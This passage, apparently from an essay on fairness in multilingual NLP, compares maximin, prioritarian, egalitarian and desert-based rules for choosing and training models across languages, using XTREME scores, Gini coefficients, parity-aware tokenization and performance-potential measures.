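The rules differ more sharply on XTREME. XLM-R has the highest average on all nine tasks, but on three of them the Rawlsian choice is MMTE, a model Google built from a multilingual translation system. The table gives the scores Choudhury and Deshpande used. The worst-served languages come from *XTREME* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark.

| Task | XLM-R average | XLM-R lowest | MMTE average | MMTE lowest |
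|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 72.6 | 15.9 (Japanese) | 72.3 | 43.1 (Thai) |
| Named entity recognition | 65.4 | 1.3 (Thai) | 58.3 | 3.9 (Thai) |
| Question answering (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 (Korean) | 58.1 | 49.9 (Korean) |

(The tagging averages come from an earlier version of *XTREME*. After a correction to the French scores they are 73.8 and 73.5, with the same minimums.)

Part-of-speech tagging is the strongest example in favor of maximin. XLM-R scores higher than MMTE in 26 of the 33 languages, but it trails by 33 points in Japanese, 27 in Yoruba and 42 in Chinese. The averages barely show these gaps. A utilitarian who counts people would also choose MMTE, because Chinese has over a billion speakers and the losses elsewhere are mostly small. The example is therefore a stronger argument against the unweighted average than against utilitarianism.

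It is also not an example of helping a language with few resources. Japanese had about 1.2 million Wikipedia articles at the time, and Yoruba about 30,000. The problem may lie in how XLM-R splits text into pieces before processing it. *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models* (2022) reports that measures of this splitting are far higher for XLM-R than for mBERT in Chinese and Japanese, but similar in most other languages. The worst-served language is often not the one with the least data, so maximin does not directly serve the purpose that Choudhury and Deshpande ascribe to multilingual models.

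Maximin does worst on named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. XLM-R scores higher than MMTE in 35 of 40 languages and is seven points better on average. MMTE still wins under maximin because it scores 3.9 in Thai and XLM-R scores 1.3, though neither score is of any use to a Thai speaker.

Choudhury and Deshpande anticipate this kind of problem. They advise researchers to examine languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any principle, and to include or exclude them on practical grounds such as the reliability of the test set. The Thai data may be unreliable. All four models in XTREME score below 4, and *English Intermediate-Task Training Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Too* (2020) reports only 2.2 for XLM-R. *BHASA* (2023), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, excludes this dataset. Its developers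 noted that a program had produced the labels and that the dataset's own creators called it a "silver standard".

It makes sense to suspect the test when every model fails, though the models may all share a weakness. The models are the more likely cause when only some fail, as in Japanese tagging, where XLM-R scores 15.9 and the other three models score about 49. Japanese should therefore not be excluded as an outlier. Thai tagging scores on XGLUE were also low, but *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) reports about 69% for ChatGPT and 57.9% for XLM-R, so much better results were possible on that test.

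Under maximin, excluding a single language can change which model is chosen. Without Thai, the Rawlsian choice for entity recognition is mBERT, with a minimum of 29.0 against 28.9 for MMTE. Without Yoruba, the choice for tagging is XLM, with 49.0 against 43.1 (on the corrected scores). Researchers should therefore decide on exclusions before they see which model benefits. They should also report them, because an excluded language loses the protection that maximin is supposed to offer. For example, XTREME's version of TyDiQA omits Thai and Japanese because the lack of spaces between words breaks some tools, according to TensorFlow's description of the dataset.

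### Maximin and milder forms of priority

Choudhury and Deshpande use "prioritarian" and "Rawlsian" as near-synonyms. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but most of them do not give the worst-off absolute priority. One way to express the milder view is to add up the square roots of the scores, so that each extra point counts for less as a language's score rises:

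$$\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{a_{ij}}.$$

Maximin selects a model with scores of 60 and 41 over one with 90 and 40. The milder rule adds the square roots of the scores, which gives about 14.1 for the first model and 15.8 for the second, so it selects the second. But it selects scores of 68 and 58 over 90 and 40, even though the first pair's average is two points lower. The extra weight it gives a language shrinks as that language's results improve, unlike a fixed weight for Bodo.

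On the published XTREME scores, MMTE has a higher sum of square roots than XLM-R in part-of-speech tagging, where XLM-R fails badly in three languages. XLM-R has the higher sum in entity recognition and question answering. These rankings seem better than maximin's, at least for entity recognition, where maximin gives up so much for a negligible gain in Thai. The square root is an arbitrary choice, and a function that curves more sharply would come closer to maximin.

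Most of Choudhury and Deshpande's arguments for the Rawlsian rule support this milder view equally well. If multilingual models exist to help badly served languages, gains in those languages should count for more, but that does not mean gains elsewhere should count for nothing until the minimum is as high as it can be. Only the formal derivation rules out the sum of square roots. It does so through the rescaling condition, since squaring every score turns the sum back into an ordinary total. The condition assumes that a score means the same thing in every language, which is doubtful.

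Choudhury and Deshpande also recommend supplementing the XTREME leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score, with rankings based on various principles of fairness, including the Rawlsian one. This would take little extra work because the scores for each language already exist, and readers could then see at a glance that a model like XLM-R fails in Japanese.

### Training for the worst-served language

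Maximin can also guide training. Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, modified a method that prepares a model to learn a new language from a few labelled examples. The standard version minimises the average error across the training languages. Their minimax version keeps shifting weight towards the languages where the model does worst, much like the worst-case weights in Choudhury and Deshpande's argument. Their Neyman-Pearson version still minimises the average error but adds a growing penalty for any language whose error exceeds a fixed limit.

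They applied all three versions to mBERT. For part-of-speech tagging, they trained on 99 annotated text collections and tested on 16 others, which covered 14 languages from small or isolated families. They gave the model 0, 5, 10 or 20 labelled examples of each new language. For the two alternatives, the table shows results obtained with an optimiser the researchers designed for such contests between model and opponent.

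| Training goal | Average, no examples | Lowest, no examples | Average, 20 examples | Lowest, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 51.5 | 24.1 | 69.5 | 44.9 |
| Minimax | 52.5 | 16.4 | 70.3 | 45.2 |
| Neyman-Pearson | 53.1 | 22.6 | 70.0 | 48.1 |

Without examples, minimax training raised the average by one point but lowered the minimum by almost eight points, the opposite of what one would expect. With an ordinary optimiser, its minimum was 20.4, still below that of standard training, while the Neyman-Pearson version reached 26.8. With 20 examples, minimax and Neyman-Pearson training both did at least slightly better than standard training on both measures.

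In question answering, whether minimax training raised the lowest score across languages depended on how the researchers scored the answers. Without examples, minimax training with the ordinary optimiser raised the lowest score from 51.1 to 53.1 when partly correct answers earned credit, but reduced it from 42.8 to 41.0 when only exact answers counted. Ponti and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few languages to guide the method.

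The results were probably mixed because the opponent can only pick among the training languages. It put most weight on languages such as Coptic, which has a rare script, and Vietnamese, which had no relatives in the training data. Doing better on those does not guarantee a better result on the hardest new language. Choudhury and Deshpande's rule for choosing between finished models avoids this problem for the languages on the test, where the scores are known, but not for the many languages that no benchmark covers.

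## Equal performance, desert and the limits of the scores

Averaging and maximin both rank a model higher if it improves in every language, but the equal-performance rule may not. It favours the model whose scores differ least between languages, so it ranks a model that scores 0.5 in two languages above one that scores 0.9 and 0.6, although speakers of both languages would be better off with the second. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

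Choudhury and Deshpande reject the rule for much the same reason. They call equal accuracy "a desirable long-term goal" but "a constraint and not an objective in itself". Researchers who work on fairness between social groups often treat equal accuracy as a constraint, maximising average accuracy while limiting the gaps between groups. But such a limit can also cause levelling down. If the largest gap allowed is 0.1, the team must still choose 0.5 and 0.5 over 0.9 and 0.6. A model that stays within the limit on its training data may also exceed it on new data.

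The case for equality is strongest where speakers compete. If applicants for the same university places use a model to help them write, some in one language and some in another, improving the model only in the better-served language hurts the other group, even though the model's score in that group's language stays the same. A wide gap may also push people away from a smaller language. A Bodo speaker who knows Hindi has more reason to switch when the model scores 30 points higher in Hindi than when it scores five points higher, even if its Bodo score has also risen. These are good reasons to count a gap as a harm, but not as the only consideration.

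Choudhury and Deshpande expect maximin to bring languages' scores closer together as resources for all of them grow. Gaps must eventually shrink because accuracy cannot exceed 1. Once the lowest score is 0.9, for example, no gap can be larger than 0.1. Before then, maximin allows gaps to widen.

*Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (Rust and Søgaard, 2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's error across languages, and credits this equality rule to Choudhury and Deshpande. Their 2021 paper contains no such definition, and it recommends maximin to researchers who want to put fairness first.

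Rust and Søgaard also point out that a model can easily meet the definition. They ask whether a model can be both fair between languages and differentially private, meaning that removing any one training example barely changes the probabilities of its outputs. They note that random output trivially achieves both. On XNLI, which has three possible answers, random guessing is right about a third of the time in every language. Their more interesting example is a model that represents a sentence and all its translations identically, so it performs equally well in every language. They acknowledge that there is no obvious way to build a useful one.

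### Measuring inequality in Indian languages

Khanuja and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, to measure how unequal a model's scores are. If $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ are the scores in $n$ languages, from lowest to highest, the coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}(2i - n - 1)\,y_i}{n\sum_{i} y_i}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all languages score equally and approaches 1 when one language out of many has the entire total. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give a coefficient of 0.1. Khanuja and colleagues prefer it to the standard deviation partly because it stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same number. This is a doubtful advantage for accuracy, since scores of 0.3 and 0.2 also give 0.1.

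The result also depends on whether we count right or wrong answers. Suppose a model's accuracy in two languages rises from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.98 and 0.92. The Gini coefficient of the accuracies falls from 0.1 to about 0.02. But the second language's error rate is still four times the first's, so the Gini coefficient of the error rates stays at 0.3.

Khanuja and colleagues applied the measure to English and the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Even the best models averaged about 0.76 across four tasks, which the paper compares with estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income inequality. But most of the 23 languages had no test data, and the calculation gives those languages a score of zero. The table shows the effect for the large version of XLM-R, fine-tuned on English.

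| Task | Languages with a test | Gini, all 23 languages | Gini, tested languages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | 10 | 0.60 | 0.084 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 6 | 0.75 | 0.060 |
| Sentence inference (XNLI) | 3 | 0.88 | 0.049 |
| Question answering | 4 | 0.83 | 0.026 |

If $k$ of $n$ languages have tests and the Gini coefficient of their scores is $G_k$, counting the untested languages as zeros makes the overall coefficient $1 - \frac{k}{n}(1 - G_k)$. With three tested languages out of 23, the result is 0.87 even if those three have identical scores. The high figures therefore mostly reflect missing tests. A zero is a fair way to record that nobody has shown the model to work in Bodo, but it doesn't measure how well the model performs in that language.

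This undermines their conclusion that no model has addressed the disparity, which they base on average scores rising from model to model while the Gini coefficient barely changes. In entity recognition, the average is 68.0 for XLM-R and 77.6 for MuRIL, a model built for Indian languages, while the coefficient over all 23 languages falls only from 0.60 to 0.59. Among the ten tested languages, however, it falls sharply, from 0.084 to 0.047.

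### Equalising the cost of text

Inequality is easier to measure in tokenization, which splits text into pieces called tokens before a model processes it. Many providers charge by the token, and more tokens also take longer to process. If a sentence takes twice as many tokens in Telugu as in English, a Telugu speaker pays these providers twice as much for the same content.

The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the training text. It might first join "t" and "h" and later join "th" and "e". Because English and other large languages supply most of the text, they get most of the merges. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed how the algorithm picks each pair. Before every merge, it finds the language whose text is currently the least compressed,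 then merges the most frequent pair in that language. The new token is available to all languages. If $\mathbf{m}$ is a list of $K$ merges and $\mathrm{CR}(\ell; \tau_{\mathbf{m}})$ is the compression rate it gives language $\ell$, the aim is

$$\max_{\mathbf{m}:\,|\mathbf{m}|=K}\;\min_{\ell}\;\mathrm{CR}(\ell;\tau_{\mathbf{m}}).$$

This is maximin, but Foroutan and colleagues use it as a means to equality. They judge success by the Gini coefficient of the number of tokens each language needs for translations of the same sentences. With 30 languages and 128,000 tokens, the coefficient fell 89%, from 0.064 to 0.007, while overall compression barely changed (from 0.0275 to 0.0276, where higher is better).

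Maximin works well here because the vocabulary has a fixed size, so a merge chosen for one language takes a place that another could have had. Helping the worst-off language at each step tends to make compression more equal across languages. But a language that can hardly be compressed any further could use up many merges for almost no gain, much as maximin can require large sacrifices to raise the lowest score by one point. One version of the algorithm prevents this by limiting each language to twice its equal share of the last 100 merges. Its coefficient was 0.009, so the limit reduced equality very little.

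To check for side effects, Foroutan and colleagues trained language models with three billion parameters and tested them in 22 languages. They used a compromise version of the tokenizer, which makes the first half of its merges in the usual way. Accuracy rose in 14 languages and fell in six, mostly by less than the margin of error. This is reassuring, but the evidence is weak because many scores were close to chance. In Bengali, for instance, the model with the usual tokenizer scored 24.95%, and random guessing yields 25%.

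### Rights, luck and work

Choudhury and Deshpande also consider views that start from what each language is owed. Some earlier critics of multilingual models objected that developers claimed success across all languages after testing only a few. Choudhury and Deshpande take this objection to imply that every language has an equal claim to technology, however many speakers it has. They connect this idea with the "transfer gap" that XTREME's developers proposed, the average difference between the pivot language's score and the scores of the other languages. As with other measures of equality, making the model worse in English would reduce the gap.

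Other critics asked whether multilingual models help small languages at all. Wu and Dredze found that in the 30% of languages with the least pre-training text, mBERT did worse than a system with no pre-trained model. Pratik Joshi, Choudhury and others argued in a 2020 paper that such models do nothing for the 88% of the world's languages that lack even unlabelled text. Choudhury and Deshpande call the underlying principle libertarian, because it accepts gaps between languages as long as every language benefits.

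This adds a test that maximin lacks. Suppose two multilingual models both score lowest in Bodo, one at 0.55 and the other at 0.50, while a small model trained only on Bodo scores 0.65. Maximin selects the first multilingual model, but Bodo speakers would do better with the separate one. Choudhury and Deshpande's proposed formula for the libertarian view does not make this comparison. It averages the scores, weighting each language in proportion to the resources used in training, which would give English a very large weight and could hide a loss in Bodo.

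Other critics urged researchers to build labelled data for more languages instead of relying on zero-shot transfer. Choudhury and Deshpande link this position to desert, the idea that people should get what they have earned. On this view, a performance gap between languages is acceptable if it reflects how much work people have put into each language, but not if it comes from features of the languages themselves, which are a matter of luck. A model fine-tuned on English tends to do better in Dutch than in Japanese because Dutch is more like English. Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models*, give the example of Yoruba, whose number system is based on twenty. Few of mBERT's other training languages have such a system, so the model may handle Yoruba numbers less well.

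But the people who build labelled data are usually not the people who benefit from it. Companies and universities decide which languages to label, and Blasi and colleagues found that the amount of research on a language follows its users' economic output more closely than their number. A Wolof speaker has done nothing to deserve a worse model than a French speaker gets, since the amount of labelled Wolof is as much a matter of luck for her as Wolof grammar is. The argument from desert is stronger for communities that build their own data, such as those that work with Masakhane, an organisation that collects data in African languages. Developers who use such data may owe those communities a model that works for them, but this does not justify giving other languages less.

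Dividing labelled data more evenly among languages can also benefit users overall. Khanuja and colleagues compared ways to allocate 10,000 labelled examples for entity recognition. With English examples only, the large version of MuRIL reached a speaker-weighted average of 70.5 across ten languages. With the examples divided equally among seven languages, it reached 79.6. When an algorithm selected the most useful language for each new example, the resulting split was nearly equal and the model reached 79.9.

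### What a language can currently achieve

Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, reject equal scores as impractical while digital resources are so unequal. They propose equal opportunity instead: a fair model lets every language reach the level that is realistic given current resources. They call that level the "performance potential" and estimate it for each language $\ell$ and task $t$ as a sum:

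$$P_{\ell,t} = b + L_\ell + T_t.$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, $L_\ell$ is the effect of the language and $T_t$ the effect of the task. The actual score $s_{\ell,t,m}$ of model $m$ also includes the effect of that model and an unexplained remainder. The potential leaves these out, so it is the score that a typical model would get. Dividing the actual score by the potential gives the performance realisation ratio:

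$$\mathrm{PRR}_{\ell,t,m} = \frac{s_{\ell,t,m}}{P_{\ell,t}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the model does better than expected for that language and task. The measure of unfairness is the standard deviation of a model's ratios divided by their mean.

Hu and colleagues applied this to 1,364 published scores for 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. Better models were not always fairer. GPT-4 had a higher average ratio than mBERT (1.07 against 1.04) but also more unfairness (0.23 against 0.19). With the questions translated into English, GPT-4's unfairness fell to 0.10 and its average ratio rose to 1.11.

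Separating languages from tasks also corrects an error in ranking languages by average score. Haitian Creole ranks tenth of 53 on that measure, but it appears in only one dataset, on which models generally do well. Ranked by estimated potential, it is 34th. The method makes the simplifying assumption that a task is harder or easier by the same number of points in every language, but the ranking of languages was similar on two other benchmarks.

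The proposal excuses neglect when it is used as a standard of fairness. The estimated potential is 79.96 for Dutch and 22.91 for Wolof, so a model that scores 80 in Dutch and 23 in Wolof has a ratio of about 1 in both and counts as almost perfectly fair. Hu and colleagues describe potential as what is achievable with the available resources, but they calculate it from what existing models achieve. If every developer neglects Wolof, its estimated potential is low and the ratio does not reflect the neglect.

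A model can even score as less fair after its developer improves it in a neglected language. Suppose a company raises its model's Wolof score from 23 to 46 and leaves Dutch at 80. If the potentials stay roughly the same, the model's ratio is now about 2 in Wolof and 1 in Dutch, so it counts as less fair, although Wolof speakers have gained and nobody has lost. The ratios are useful for finding models that are unusually uneven compared with their rivals. The potentials themselves, which Hu and colleagues also publish, are a better guide to which languages developers have neglected.

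### Whether the scores are comparable

All these rules rely on the assumptions that a score of 0.6 means about the same in every language and that the testing method does not favour one model. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* gives reason to doubt the second assumption. The researchers tested models in 101 languages on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. In one method, they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. In another, they asked the model in English which sentence was correct. The table shows average accuracy for four models trained to follow instructions.

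| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1 | 82.3 |

Llama 3 scores three points higher than Gemma 4 with one method and 25 points lower with the other. A chatbot user will care more about the second method, while a researcher studying what a model has learned may prefer the first. The method also affects the gaps between languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* reports that putting a short sentence in the tested language before each pair raised accuracy in low-resource languages but made almost no difference in high-resource ones.

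Low-resource languages also have fewer test items, which is a particular problem for maximin. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.65 in each of ten languages, and each test has 50 questions. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 0.55. With 5,000 questions per language, it would be about 0.64. The average would be close to 0.65 in both cases. A Rawlsian who compares models on small tests may therefore choose the luckier one, and an egalitarian may measure inequality that does not exist.

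Translating one test into many languages keeps the content the same but can make the test less relevant. In *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023) advise against direct translation where fairness is critical, because it misses what matters locally. Their survey is mainly about social bias, such as stereotypes about gender or religion. India and Nepal both have caste hierarchies, for example, but the castes and the words for them differ, so a test written for one country may miss prejudice in the other. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that fairness datasets covering all the world's languages and cultures are "infeasible". This is convincing for social bias, but narrow skills are easier to test in many languages. A program generated the sentence pairs in 101 languages from existing grammatical annotations, though they test only agreement between subjects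 and verbs.

### Predicting the missing scores

Most languages a model supports are missing from most tests. Srinivasan and colleagues counted 7 languages in MLQA, 11 in the question-answering test XQuAD and 15 in XNLI, while mBERT and XLM-R each supported about 100. A model's lowest score is therefore only the lowest among the languages tested, and testing more languages can lower it but never raise it.

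Choudhury has worked on this problem since 2021. With Srinivasan and others, he trained a program to predict a model's score in a language from four features: how much text in that language the model was trained on, how common the language's grammatical features were in the training data, how much vocabulary it shared with the pivot language, and how different the two languages were. For languages not used to train the program, the average error was about two points on XNLI, where scores vary little anyway, but 10 to 15 points on part-of-speech tagging and entity recognition. The error was often about half as large when the program's training included some scores for the language.

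*LITMUS Predictor* (Srinivasan, Kholkar and colleagues, 2022) turned this approach into a tool that also helps teams decide which languages to label data in next, to improve either performance or fairness. The latest version, *Litmus (Re)Agent* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), uses AI agents built on GPT-4.1 to search published papers for related results and estimate the missing one. On 1,500 questions covering six tasks, its predicted scores were off by about 10 points on average, compared with about 16 for GPT-4.1 alone. When asked to name the best model or language, it was right only 21.6% of the time.

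Errors of this size make the predictions too imprecise for choosing between models with similar scores. On XGLUE, the lowest scores of competing models often differed by less than two points. An average error is also a poor guide to the unusual failures that matter most to a Rawlsian. XLM-R scored 15.9 in Japanese tagging although it was trained on plenty of Japanese text, so a prediction based mainly on the amount of text would probably have missed the problem. The predictions are more useful for deciding which languages to test next. A team that can afford test sets in only five more languages could pick those with the lowest predicted scores, then apply its chosen rule to the measured results.
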